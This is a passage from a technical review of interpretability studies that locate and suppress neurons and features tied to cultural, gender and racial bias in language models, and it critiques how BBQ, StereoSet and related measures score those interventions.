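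Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, found the strongest effects much later in the network. They asked 18 models to name figures from ten mythologies, such as the Finnish sun god, and swapped the residual stream between prompts about two cultures. The model's preferred name changed most often when they made the swap in the last quarter of the network. However, swapping the whole stream just before the output is almost the same as swapping the answer, so one would expect a late peak for nearly any property.

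Linear probes on the residual stream identified the mythology with a peak accuracy of 61% to 88%, but the models gave the right name only 9% to 43% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent cultural differences that they fail to express. However, a classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 60%, which makes the probes' accuracy less impressive.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found cultural information in every layer of Gemma-2-9B. They removed country names from statements about 22 countries and trained a probe on each layer to identify the country. The best probe scored 53.2 on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100, compared with 4.5 for guessing, and all the probes scored above 30. Sparse autoencoder features in the early layers responded to words such as "Indian", while features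 in the last layers responded to cuisines and institutions.

Khanuja and colleagues also steered the model by adding a country's features to the residual stream. Two AI judges compared the steered text with what the model wrote when prompted with "I am from [country]." They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of cases and less faithful in 24%. For Egypt and Israel, steering alone did worse than the prompt.

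### What "culture" means in each dataset

In MUREL, a culture is a language community, so all English speakers belong to one culture. BLEnD mostly uses countries, though it treats Assam and West Java separately. Zhao and colleagues use country-language pairs and pool six of them into a single Indian group. WorldValuesBench was built to predict individuals' survey answers, but Yamamoto and colleagues scored the models against the most common answer in each country, which leaves out everyone who answered differently.

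These choices affect which neurons a search finds. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their search for culture-general neurons in Gemma using the etiquette questions in NormAd instead of BLEnD. They found 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were also in the BLEnD set. That is far more than the 70 or so expected by chance, but about five-sixths of the NormAd neurons were not in the BLEnD set.

Silencing the neurons found only with NormAd lowered the score on held-out etiquette questions by 4.9 points and the BLEnD score by 2.0. Silencing those found only with BLEnD lowered the etiquette score by 4.3 points and the BLEnD score by 12.8. Knowledge of everyday life therefore seems to help with etiquette, but the neurons for individual countries showed no clear pattern on NormAd. The "Mexican" neurons are best described as helping a model answer questions about everyday facts in Mexico, with little evidence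 that they represent Mexican values or manners.

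## Gender and stereotype neurons in language models

To study stereotypes in a language model, researchers usually measure a difference between two groups in the model's output, such as a higher probability for "she" than for "he" after a sentence about a nurse. They then look for the neurons that produce the difference and turn them off. Questions about snacks or etiquette have right answers, so for those researchers can instead look for the neurons that help a model answer correctly.

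### One sentence about a nurse

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied a method from research on cause and effect to GPT-2, treating neurons as mediators. Causal mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through a mediator. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches, they may take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The drug then has an indirect effect on the illness through the aspirin, which is the mediator, and a direct effect that bypasses it.

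After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find one neuron's indirect effect, they kept the sentence about the nurse but gave that neuron the activation it has in the sentence about the man. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1, or 0.5. To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its activation for "nurse". If the ratio then reached only 12.6, the direct effect would be 12.6 / 0.14 − 1, or 89.

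The analysis used 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing the top 4% of neurons (roughly 400) had as much effect as changing all of them.

Like neuron 221 in BERT, these are residual-stream coordinates rather than MLP neurons, taken at the position of the profession word. Of the top 4%, 57% were in the first layer or in the word embeddings, the model's starting vectors. Copying coordinates from "man" to "nurse" this early partly replaces one word with the other, so it is not surprising that the pronoun changes too.

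The total effect also measures more than stereotyping. If GPT-2 had no assumption about the gender of nurses, its ratio for "nurse" would be 1, but the total effect would still be 12.1, because "he" is the usual pronoun for a man. Some of the top neurons may therefore encode the fact that a man is male rather than the assumption that a nurse is female. Training does create the effect, which averaged 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights.

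When Vig and colleagues changed the neurons in GPT-2 small one at a time, the indirect effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another, but neurons that act independently could produce much the same gap, because the effect is a change in a ratio and such changes multiply. For example, if each of 400 neurons raised the ratio by 1.2%, their separate effects would add up to 4.8, but changing them all together would multiply the ratio by 1.012⁴⁰⁰, or about 118.

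### Integrated gap gradients

In *The Devil Is in the Neurons*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced integrated gap gradients (IG²), a score for how much an MLP neuron contributes to the gap between two groups. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which predict missing words, using sentences such as "The gender of this lonely person is ___". The adjective expresses a judgement but gives no information about gender, so an unbiased model would not favor "female" or "male".

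Suppose the researchers set one neuron's activation to w and leave the rest of the network alone. The gap in the model's probabilities is then

G(w) = |P(female | w) − P(male | w)|

Let a be the activation that the neuron actually has in this sentence. IG² raises the neuron from 0 to a and adds up the slope of the gap, G′, along the way:

IG² = a × ∫ G′(αa) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

A computer can't evaluate this integral exactly, so Liu and colleagues approximate it with 20 equal steps:

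IG² ≈ (a / 20) × Σₖ G′(ka / 20), with k running from 1 to 20

Following the whole path matters because a neuron's influence can level off. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2, scored in four steps instead of 20, might have a gap slope of 0.25 at an activation of 0.5, 0.12 at 1, 0.03 at 1.5 and 0 at 2. Its score is (2 / 4) × (0.25 + 0.12 + 0.03 + 0), or 0.20, so it adds about 20 percentage points to the gap. Yamamoto and colleagues' score for culture neurons would miss this neuron because it uses only the slope at the observed activation, which is 0 here.

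The integral of a slope is the total change, so the exact value of IG² is G(a) − G(0), the amount the gap would shrink if the neuron were set to zero. IG² therefore estimates the effect of ablating a single neuron and, like single-neuron ablation, can miss neurons that duplicate one another's effects.

### Suppressing the neurons in BERT

Liu and colleagues tested 19 pairs of groups with 600 adjectives and kept the neurons whose scores were at least 20% of the highest. This left an average of 14.57 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons for ethnicity, 1.09 for gender and fewer than four for each of the other dimensions, such as age and religion.

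They checked these neurons using FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on anti-stereotypical text. For gender and negative adjectives, setting the chosen neurons to zero shrank the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations widened it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons made very little difference. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute to the gap, although setting them to zero left 77% of it in place.

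The neurons were also specific to one comparison. In BERT, searches that used the same ethnic pair and type of adjective but differently worded sentences shared about 11 neurons. Searches with a different pair or type of adjective shared only 0.34 on average. So BERT does not seem to have general ethnicity neurons, and removing the neurons for one pair of groups would probably have little effect on another.

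Liu and colleagues then used StereoSet, a test that compares stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and nonsensical versions of a sentence. In one example, girls are more "soft", more "determined" or more "fish" than boys. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped version as more likely than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score is the percentage in which it rates a meaningful version as more likely than the nonsensical one, and should be close to 100.

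Suppressing the IG² neurons improved BERT's stereotype score from 56.9 to 52.8 and barely lowered its language modelling score, from 87.3 to 86.6. Suppressing every neuron that contributed to the probability of either group, whether or not it contributed to the gap, improved the stereotype score further, to 51.0, but reduced the language modelling score to 31.5, which is worse than guessing. A badly damaged model can therefore get a better stereotype score than one that still works.

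### What the BBQ score measures

The same problem affects *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a widely used test of stereotyping with 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The options are the older person, the younger person, and an answer such as "cannot be determined". The short version gives no clue, so the last option is correct. A longer version adds that the younger person could not remember people's names.

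Each scene also comes with the opposite question, in this case "Who was not forgetful?" A model that always names the older person gives one stereotyped answer and one that goes against the stereotype, so a general preference for one group does not count as stereotyping.

For scenes without a clue, the bias score is

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1)

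Suppose a model answers 300 such questions. It correctly declines to choose in 120, gives the stereotyped answer in 153 and goes against the stereotype in 27. Its accuracy is 0.40, and 85% of the answers that name a person are stereotyped, so its score is (1 − 0.40) × (2 × 0.85 − 1) = 0.42. The formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions, which gives the same result, (153 − 27) / 300 = 0.42.

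A model that answers at random will choose each option about 100 times, so its score will be about (100 − 100) / 300, or zero, the same as for a model that correctly declines to choose every time. If damage made the model in the example guess on half of the questions, its score would fall by half, to about 0.21, even though its stereotypes had not changed. A lower score is evidence of less stereotyping only if the model can still answer questions.

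### Three models in four languages

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) used BBQ to compare IG² with activation probability entropy, the score other researchers had used for language and culture neurons. They tested three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability and socioeconomic status. Some dimensions were unavailable in some languages.

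For IG², they used CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women are always too sensitive about things" and the same sentence about men. They replaced the group with a blank and asked the model to fill it in with one word. They subtracted the probability of the less stereotyped answer from that of the more stereotyped one and, unlike Liu and colleagues, kept the sign of the difference, so a high score means that a neuron pushes the model towards the stereotype. They selected the 500 neurons with the highest scores.

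The entropy method compared how often each neuron was active on sentences with each kind of stereotype and on sentences from Wikipedia, which served as unbiased text. Because the Wikipedia sentences did not match the stereotyped ones in subject or style, a neuron that responds to any mention of religion could be mistaken for a religious-bias neuron.

The researchers set the chosen neurons to zero and measured bias on BBQ scenes that give no clue to the answer. They also tested general knowledge after suppressing the IG² neurons.

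| Model | Bias score before | Entropy neurons off | IG² neurons off | Knowledge score before | IG² neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

IG² reduced the bias score more than the entropy method did in every model, even though the entropy method chose more neurons (an average of about 750 to 1,700 per dimension). In German, suppressing the neurons it chose raised Llama's bias score from 0.21 to 0.30.

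The raw drop in Llama's knowledge score understates its loss, because guessing among the four options would already score 0.25. Llama lost 36% of its margin over guessing, Gemma 14% and Olmo 9%. If the models had begun to guess on the same shares of BBQ questions, their bias scores would have fallen to about 0.30 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.35 for Olmo. The actual scores were lower, at 0.07, 0.47 and 0.29. By this rough estimate, general damage could explain a little over 40% of Llama's improvement, more than 60% of Gemma's and less than 40% of Olmo's.

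The estimate assumes that suppression harms performance equally on both kinds of test, which may be wrong. Most of Llama's IG² neurons were in its last two layers, and some might help it follow instructions about answer format. Answers to the BBQ prompts are supposed to be only the letter A, B or C, and a model that kept choosing the same letter would also score close to zero if the order of the options varied.

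Gamboa and colleagues do not report how often the models chose the "cannot be determined" option, or how accurate they were on scenes that give the answer. Those figures would help show whether the models were guessing, because a model that guesses would be right only a third of the time, whether or not the scene gives the answer. *PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation of BBQ, includes accuracy on both kinds of scene among its standard measures.

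The choice of stereotypes is also a problem. The bias score is an average over the 150 stereotypes that each model showed most strongly before any change, with the strongest weighted most. Stereotypes chosen for their extreme scores will tend to score lower after almost any disturbance to the model. Suppressing 500 random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the drop this explains, but the paper reports no such control. Suppressing the entropy neurons is a partial substitute, and it had little effect in Gemma and Olmo.

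The researchers also searched for neurons separately for each language and each dimension. Pairs of languages shared 7% to 31% of their 500 neurons, and pairs of dimensions shared 11% to 81%, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. The neurons for gender, nationality and social class often overlapped most with those for other dimensions, so the researchers conclude that these three are central to how the models represent bias in general. But every search used the same kind of fill-in-the-blank prompt, so some of the shared neurons may just help the model fill in a blank with the name of a group.

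Filipino shared the fewest neurons with other languages, which the researchers attribute to its smaller share of the training data. However, the Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages covered all seven dimensions. Repeating the comparison with only those two dimensions for every language would show whether the language itself makes a difference.

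### Gender neurons and general neurons

In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) found both specialised and general neurons in Llama-7B. A general neuron can contribute to a biased answer because it contributes to almost every answer. After "The nurse is a", the model ranked "woman" 15th among all possible next tokens and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", it ranked "man" 4th and "woman" 189th.

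They applied the logit lens to the neurons that contributed most to both predictions. The table gives the activations of three MLP neurons that promote words for one gender and suppress words for the other.

| Neuron | Promotes | Suppresses | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, no. 17 | herself, woman, actress | himself, male | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, no. 6938 | himself, male, his | herself, woman, lady | −0.06 | 0.18 |
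| Layer 20, no. 3114 | herself, mother, woman | himself, son, male | 1.09 | −0.03 |

The neuron in layer 14 has an output vector that promotes male words, but its activation for "nurse" is negative, so it slightly promotes female words instead. Its activation and output vector therefore both help explain the stereotyped prediction, although this evidence comes from only two sentences.

Yu and Ananiadou also describe a neuron for professions in an earlier paper, *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024). The neuron's activation was 3.39 after "A woman works as a" and 0.14 after "A man works as a". They take this as proof that the neuron contains gender bias, but whether the difference reflects a stereotype depends on which professions the neuron promotes.

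Two neurons in layer 2 of Llama-7B were also among the ten most important across 1,000 gender examples. They were strongly active at the marker that opens the text, before any words, so they could not be responding to "nurse" or "guard". When Yu and Ananiadou removed these two neurons, accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 63.5% to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 51.9% to 7.5%. Ranking neurons only by their effect on gender bias could easily select these two.

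To avoid such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou excluded any that mattered mainly at the opening marker. They then tested 150 candidates individually on gender bias and arithmetic, and edited the best 50. The table compares this method with two simpler ways of choosing 50 neurons and with fine-tuning the model on examples that reverse its gender bias. The StereoSet score combines the stereotype and language modelling scores, and higher is better. WinoGender measures the difference between male and female versions of a sentence, and lower is better. The last three columns give percentages of correct answers.

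| Change to Llama-7B | StereoSet | WinoGender | Science questions | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 51.9 |
| Yu and Ananiadou's method | 61.6 | 0.81 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 52.0 |
| Neurons with largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 50.7 | 31.5 | 7.2 |
| Neurons with largest estimated contributions | 70.4 | 0.73 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

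In Vicuna, a chatbot based on Llama, editing the neurons with the largest activations gave the best StereoSet score and cut the WinoGender difference from 1.16 to 0.13, but it also reduced accuracy on science questions from 73.2% to 22.8%. Yu and Ananiadou's method barely harmed performance, but it reduced bias only slightly.

These results also show that StereoSet's language modelling score is a weak check on a model's abilities. The combined score can't exceed the language modelling score, so the model with a combined score of 70.4 still preferred meaningful sentences to nonsense at least 70.4% of the time. The language modelling score changed little after Liu and colleagues suppressed neurons in BERT, but this is therefore only limited evidence that BERT kept its other abilities.

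*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in conversations. Permanently setting bias neurons to zero gave the largest immediate reduction in bias, but the model's answers became shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even on inputs unrelated to bias. The paper proposes suppressing the neurons only when needed.

### How localized stereotypes are

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, conclude that biased knowledge is localized in small, distinct sets of neurons. They extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs, such as the idea that young people lack a work ethic, and used GPT-4o mini to write ten sentences for each, with the group left blank. They then used integrated gradients to find the BERT neurons that contributed most to the probability of the missing group. This method integrates along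 the same path as IG², but it uses the probability of one group instead of the gap between the probabilities of two.

A search of four versions of BERT found an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per stereotype. Different stereotypes shared few neurons, with an average overlap of 0.34 or less. The researchers take these small numbers as evidence that the knowledge is localized, but the numbers depend on the threshold for keeping a neuron. If one neuron had a score of 1.0 and another 1,000 had scores of 0.19, a search with a threshold of 0.2 would return only the first, although the others contribute 190 times as much in total. To show that the knowledge is localized, the researchers would need to report how much of the total effect the chosen neurons account for.

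Voria and colleagues also suppressed the neurons for all the stereotypes in a category, such as age or religion, together, in sets of about 13 to 18. They measured how much perplexity increased for the missing group, and used stereotypes from other categories as controls. The table gives the increases, which the paper expresses as ratios.

| Model | Stereotypes in the category | Stereotypes in other categories |
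|---|---|---|
| BERT base, cased | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| BERT base, uncased | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| BERT large, cased | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| BERT large, uncased | 1.75 | 1.42 |

The effect was larger for the matching category in every model, so the neurons are somewhat specific. But the effect on other categories was also substantial, and in the uncased base model it was nearly as large. The controls also required the model to name a social group, so some of these neurons may help BERT name groups in general. Sentences with other kinds of missing words could test this.

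The perplexity of a stereotyped answer can rise without the model becoming less biased. Suppose BERT gives "young" a probability of 20% and "old" 5% in a sentence about laziness. If suppressing some neurons cuts these to 10% and 2.5%, the perplexity for "young" doubles from 5 to 10, but the model still prefers "young" by four to one. Voria and colleagues did not compare the stereotyped group with an alternative, so their results could reflect either this effect or a real reduction in bias.

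The wording of the prompts raises another difficulty. For the prompt "___ are often accused of lacking work ethic", the answer "young people" may be a correct report that the stereotype exists, and a neuron that helps produce that answer might also help the model recognise prejudice.

The evidence that suppression does little harm is mixed. The researchers tested five tasks based on text from software projects and describe the changes in accuracy as within 2–3%, but accuracy on sentiment fell by an average of 23 percentage points. That average combines a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, whose accuracy did not change, with one that had no such training and lost 46 points. The fine-tuned model is the more useful guide because people normally fine-tune BERT before using it to classify text, and its result suggests that suppression can do little harm in practice.

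Voria and colleagues show that a few neurons can influence how strongly BERT associates a group with a stereotype. To show that the stereotype is localized in those neurons, they would need to remove neurons in order of their scores and track the gap between the stereotyped group and an alternative as more are removed. If the gap nearly disappeared after a few removals, but removing equally active random neurons left it unchanged, that would be strong evidence of a local code. A slow decline over hundreds or thousands of neurons would suggest a distributed one.

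## Race and ethnicity cues in language models

A text can reveal someone's race through an explicit label, such as "a Black patient", or through an indirect cue, such as a surname, a country or a need for an interpreter. Deleting the labels leaves the cues in place. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) removed words such as "African-American", "Creole" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients, and the notes on Black and White patients still differed detectably. Hu and colleagues looked for neurons that carry information from both labels and cues in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested whether changing those neurons would change the models' guesses about a patient's race.

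### From a probe to neurons

LAPE selects neurons by when they are active, and IG² by how much they add to a gap between two groups. Hu and colleagues selected them by what they write, as follows:

1. Run texts about each group through the model and average the final layer's residual stream over all the tokens.
2. Train a linear probe to identify the group from this average. The probe learns one direction, w, for each group.
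3. For every neuron in the last four MLP layers, compute the cosine similarity between its output vector v and the group's direction: score = (w · v) / (|w| |v|).
4. Take the 20 neurons with the highest scores and use the logit lens to list the tokens that each one promotes.
5. Keep the neurons whose tokens clearly fit the group.

The first set of texts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements about minorities. The probes identified whether a statement was about Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people with 75% to 78% accuracy.

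Even a random direction has 20 closest neurons. By a rough calculation, its 20 closest among the 57,344 neurons in the last four layers of Llama-3.1-8B would have cosine similarities above 0.05. Hu and colleagues list the neurons' tokens but not their cosine similarities, so the readable tokens are the main evidence that the neurons are related to race.

Most of the candidates failed that check. There were 240 candidates, 20 for each of four groups in three models, and the published lists contain only 26 of them. The other 214 were also among the neurons closest to the race directions, but their tokens did not clearly fit the group. They may still matter, because a direction can carry information about a group without promoting readable words. For example, the direction for Black people in Qwen promotes fragments of computer code and unrelated words, although Qwen's probe was about as accurate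 as the others.

### Labels, countries, surnames and spellings

The neurons that passed cover different aspects of race and ethnicity. Besides group labels and surnames, some promote place names, such as "China" and "Beijing" in Llama. One neuron in Qwen promotes "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation", and another promotes "African" together with "slave" and "slavery".

Hu and colleagues also found a neuron for colonial terms in each model when they searched for Native American neurons, and they describe this as a historically harmful association. The full token lists make that interpretation doubtful for Llama. Its neuron promotes "colon", "colonial" and "colonies", but also "Colonel", "Colin" and the last part of "semicolon", so it seems to respond to a spelling. The neuron in Qwen promotes some tokens with the same spellings, but also "imperial" and the Chinese word for "empire". In Mistral,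 the neuron promotes tokens including "imperial" and "racist", which suggest a shared meaning.

The second set of texts consisted of sentences from real hospital notes, in which *C-REACT* (Bear Don't Walk, Pichon and colleagues, 2024) had labelled mentions of race and ethnicity. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on direct mentions, which name a race, and indirect mentions, which refer to a language or country. The direct probes led mostly to neurons for labels and continents, and the indirect probes to neurons for particular countries, though some neurons appeared in both groups.

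The indirect cues reflect who the patients were. Russian is the most common language cue among the White patients, and Llama's indirect direction for "White" promotes "Russia", "Kremlin" and "Putin", which makes it closer to a direction for Russia than to one for white people. Here too, some neurons depend on spelling. One of Mistral's "White" neurons promotes "Russian" along with "Russell", "rust" and "Ruth".

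### Active for the right group?

The selection method does not use neuron activations, so it does not show whether the neurons fire on text about their group. Hu and colleagues checked this on ToxiGen. The Latino neurons had average activations of 0.83 in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen on statements about Latinos. The neurons for Black people were also active on statements about Black people in Llama and Mistral, but less so in Qwen. The Asian and Native American neurons had small or negative average activations on statements about their groups in several models.

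When its activation is negative, a neuron whose output vector promotes "Asian" makes that word less likely in statements about Asian people, much as a depletion neuron would. The label "Asian neuron" therefore describes only the neuron's output vector.

### Guessing a patient's race

For the clinical test, Hu and colleagues gave each model a sentence with only an indirect cue to race and asked it to choose among White, Black or African American, and Asian. The models had no option to answer that the sentence didn't state the person's race, so they had to guess it from language or nationality, which a careful reader might decline to do.

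Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients Asian, or 74%. This was also Qwen's most common error, but Qwen made it only 27 times. Mistral's most common error was labelling White patients Black, which it did 16 times. Many of the White patients' cues were Russian, so Llama may have been treating Russian speakers as Asian. A breakdown of its errors by language would test this.

The researchers then measured the neurons' activations on these prompts. They report that the neuron groups with consistently high activation often matched the most common error, and suggest that these neurons may cause it. The table gives average activations for the relevant neuron groups.

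| Neurons | White patients, correct answer | White patients, most common error | Patients of the neurons' own group, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Asian (direct) | 6.04 | 5.85 | 3.86 |
| Mistral, Black (direct) | 0.82 | 0.89 | −0.07 |
| Llama, Asian (direct) | −0.53 | −0.59 | −0.55 |
| Llama, Asian (indirect) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The Asian neurons in Qwen were slightly less active when the model wrongly answered "Asian" than when it correctly answered "White". They should have been more active if they caused the errors. In Mistral and Llama the differences were small. The neurons may push every answer towards one group, but their activation does not explain why a model misclassifies some White patients and not others.

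### Reversing the neurons

To test cause and effect, Hu and colleagues made every chosen neuron subtract its output vector at five times its usual strength:

new activation = −5 × |old activation|

They applied this only to patients for whom the model had made its most common error. Changing the direct neurons corrected all 27 errors in Qwen, 75% of the 16 in Mistral and about 80% of the 395 in Llama. None of these patients kept the original wrong label.

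Mistral's 75% is based on only 16 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 93%. Stronger interventions were unreliable, and Qwen failed to give a valid answer for 63% of the patients when the factor was 20 instead of 5.

The larger problem is that the test leaves out everyone the model had classified correctly. A model that could never answer "Asian" would make none of Llama's 395 errors, but it would be wrong about every Asian patient. Only two options would remain, and Llama had labelled just five White patients Black, so suppressing one word would correct most of the errors without improving the model's judgement. Applying the same intervention to Asian patients whom Llama had labelled correctly would show how many it now called White.

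Hu and colleagues also report no test with random neurons. The indirect neurons are a partial substitute, and changing them corrected fewer errors. In Llama, however, the direct set has only three neurons, which promote words for China, Chinese surnames and words for Asia. The indirect set has the same China neuron and only two others, both for India. The rejected candidates would be a better control because they lie close to the same direction but do not promote readable words for the group.

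The activations in Llama were an even worse guide to cause. The direct neurons averaged −0.59 on the misclassified patients, so they already tended to work against the answer "Asian". The intervention strengthened that effect, so it could correct the errors without removing their cause. The indirect neurons had positive activations, consistent with a role in the errors, but reversing them had less effect. Hu and colleagues infer that high activation does not necessarily mean a strong effect on the answer.

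They suggest that direct neurons have more influence because these neurons are more closely tied to producing race labels. The method makes this result likely, because it keeps neurons in the last four layers whose output vectors promote readable words for a group, and the test then requires one of those words as the answer. It would exclude neurons in earlier layers that connect an interpreter with a nationality, or a nationality with a race. If the models had to name the patient's country instead, the indirect neurons might have the larger effect.

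Hu and colleagues conclude that racial concepts are distributed over many units, and that a small set of neurons can't fully explain or control biased behavior. This may well be true, but their strongest result is evidence against it, since changing three neurons in Llama removed the wrong label from all 395 cases. The result doesn't support the claim that bias is localized either, because the intervention was very strong and the answer was very close to what the neurons output.

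### Neurons added by a demographic prompt

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, also found that activity is a poor guide to influence. They asked five models how a person with certain attributes, such as a particular race or religion, would rate a text for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. They compared the models' ratings with those of real people with those attributes.

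For each answer, they recorded the ten most active neurons in every layer at each token, with and without the demographic description. Their measure is the share of neurons that appear only with the description:

p = (neurons active with the description but not without it) / (all neurons active with it)

If 200 neurons are on the list with the description and 150 of them are also on it without the description, p is 0.25. The researchers expected attributes with a higher p to bring the model closer to human ratings.

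Of 25 correlations between p and agreement with people, across five models and five tasks, two were significantly positive at the 5% level, both for toxicity, and four were significantly negative. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the most added neurons, yet on toxicity it agreed with people best when the prompt gave no demographic information. The effect of mentioning race depended on the task. It raised Qwen's agreement on offensiveness from 0.205 to 0.256 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but lowered Llama's on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252.

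Part of p may be unrelated to demographics. Adding any phrase to a prompt will change which neurons are most active, so the measure needs a comparison with an irrelevant description, such as "a person who owns a bicycle". The study is also purely correlational, as Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge, and the correlations for politeness and offensiveness are each based on only five attributes.

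### Gender and race in patient descriptions

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed a whole layer instead of choosing neurons. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with a given disease, and the model exaggerated real differences between groups. It made 94% of multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% in the United States, and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 21%.

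To find where the model represents gender, they ran the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied one MLP layer's output at the word "Male" into the prompt about the disease. They measured the effect with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (new probability of "Male" − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If the probability rises from 0.06 to 0.53, the score is 0.47 / 0.94 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

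The best place to copy the output was layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. Copying it at normal strength did little, but doubling it made every generated patient male. Copying the output for the word "prostate" also worked, even outside medicine. It changed the pronoun from female to male in 25 of 26 sentences about workers such as nurses and secretaries.

Race was harder to change than gender. Copying one layer's output had a smaller effect, seen in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20. The researchers got better results by changing up to 11 neighbouring layers together. They conclude that gender is highly localized and race more dispersed. "Localized" here means confined to one layer, but a layer has thousands of neurons, so the information about gender could still be spread across many of them. The source words may also explain part of the difference, because "Black" and "White"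 have many meanings besides race, while "Male" has few meanings besides gender.

Ahsan and colleagues also used copying to test for bias in decisions. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, assigned each patient a race by copying activations into the model, and had the model predict whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model predicted risk more often for Black patients than for White patients, by 8.25 percentage points. The gap was 4.3 points when the prompt stated the patient's race instead. The two figures come from somewhat different prompts, and doubling the strength of the copied activations may have exaggerated the bias.

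### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched sparse autoencoder features, rather than neurons, for information about race. They used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and autoencoders trained on a middle layer, with about 16,000 features. They recorded every feature's highest activation in each hospital discharge summary, then trained a probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or White, although only 4.3% of the summaries mention race.

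In both models, the feature with the most weight in the probe responds to "African-American". By itself, it is a fairly weak indicator of race. When one Black and one White patient are picked at random, the Black patient's summary has the higher activation 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger. In the summaries, the feature also fires on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds, and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy.

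The researchers then raised this feature and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

This is strong evidence that the feature can change a judgement that has nothing to do with race, but weaker evidence about how much it normally does so. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention on separate patients, using a score that rewards "yes" answers and penalizes unnatural text. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect. The researchers had to use a later layer for it because the middle-layer features they found for "white" also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell".

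Turning the feature off had a large effect when the models invented patients. The table gives the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88 | 64 | 46 |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85 | 71 | 52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99 | 84 | 73 |

The feature fires strongly on these conditions, so they favour the method. Some of the change may also come from the autoencoder itself, as with DebiasLens in CLIP. Ahsan and Wallace do not report how the percentages change when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations with every feature left on.

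The method mostly failed on real notes. The researchers inserted either "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. In the larger model, describing the patient as African-American rather than white raised the log-odds of "yes" for fibroids by 0.51, multiplying the odds by about 1.7. Turning off nine features related to race reduced this gap by only 0.05. In the smaller model, turning off seven such features reduced the 0.18 gap for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03. The other three gaps, for cocaine abuse and for pain medication in each model, did not change. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced four of the five gaps, although it overcorrected for cocaine.

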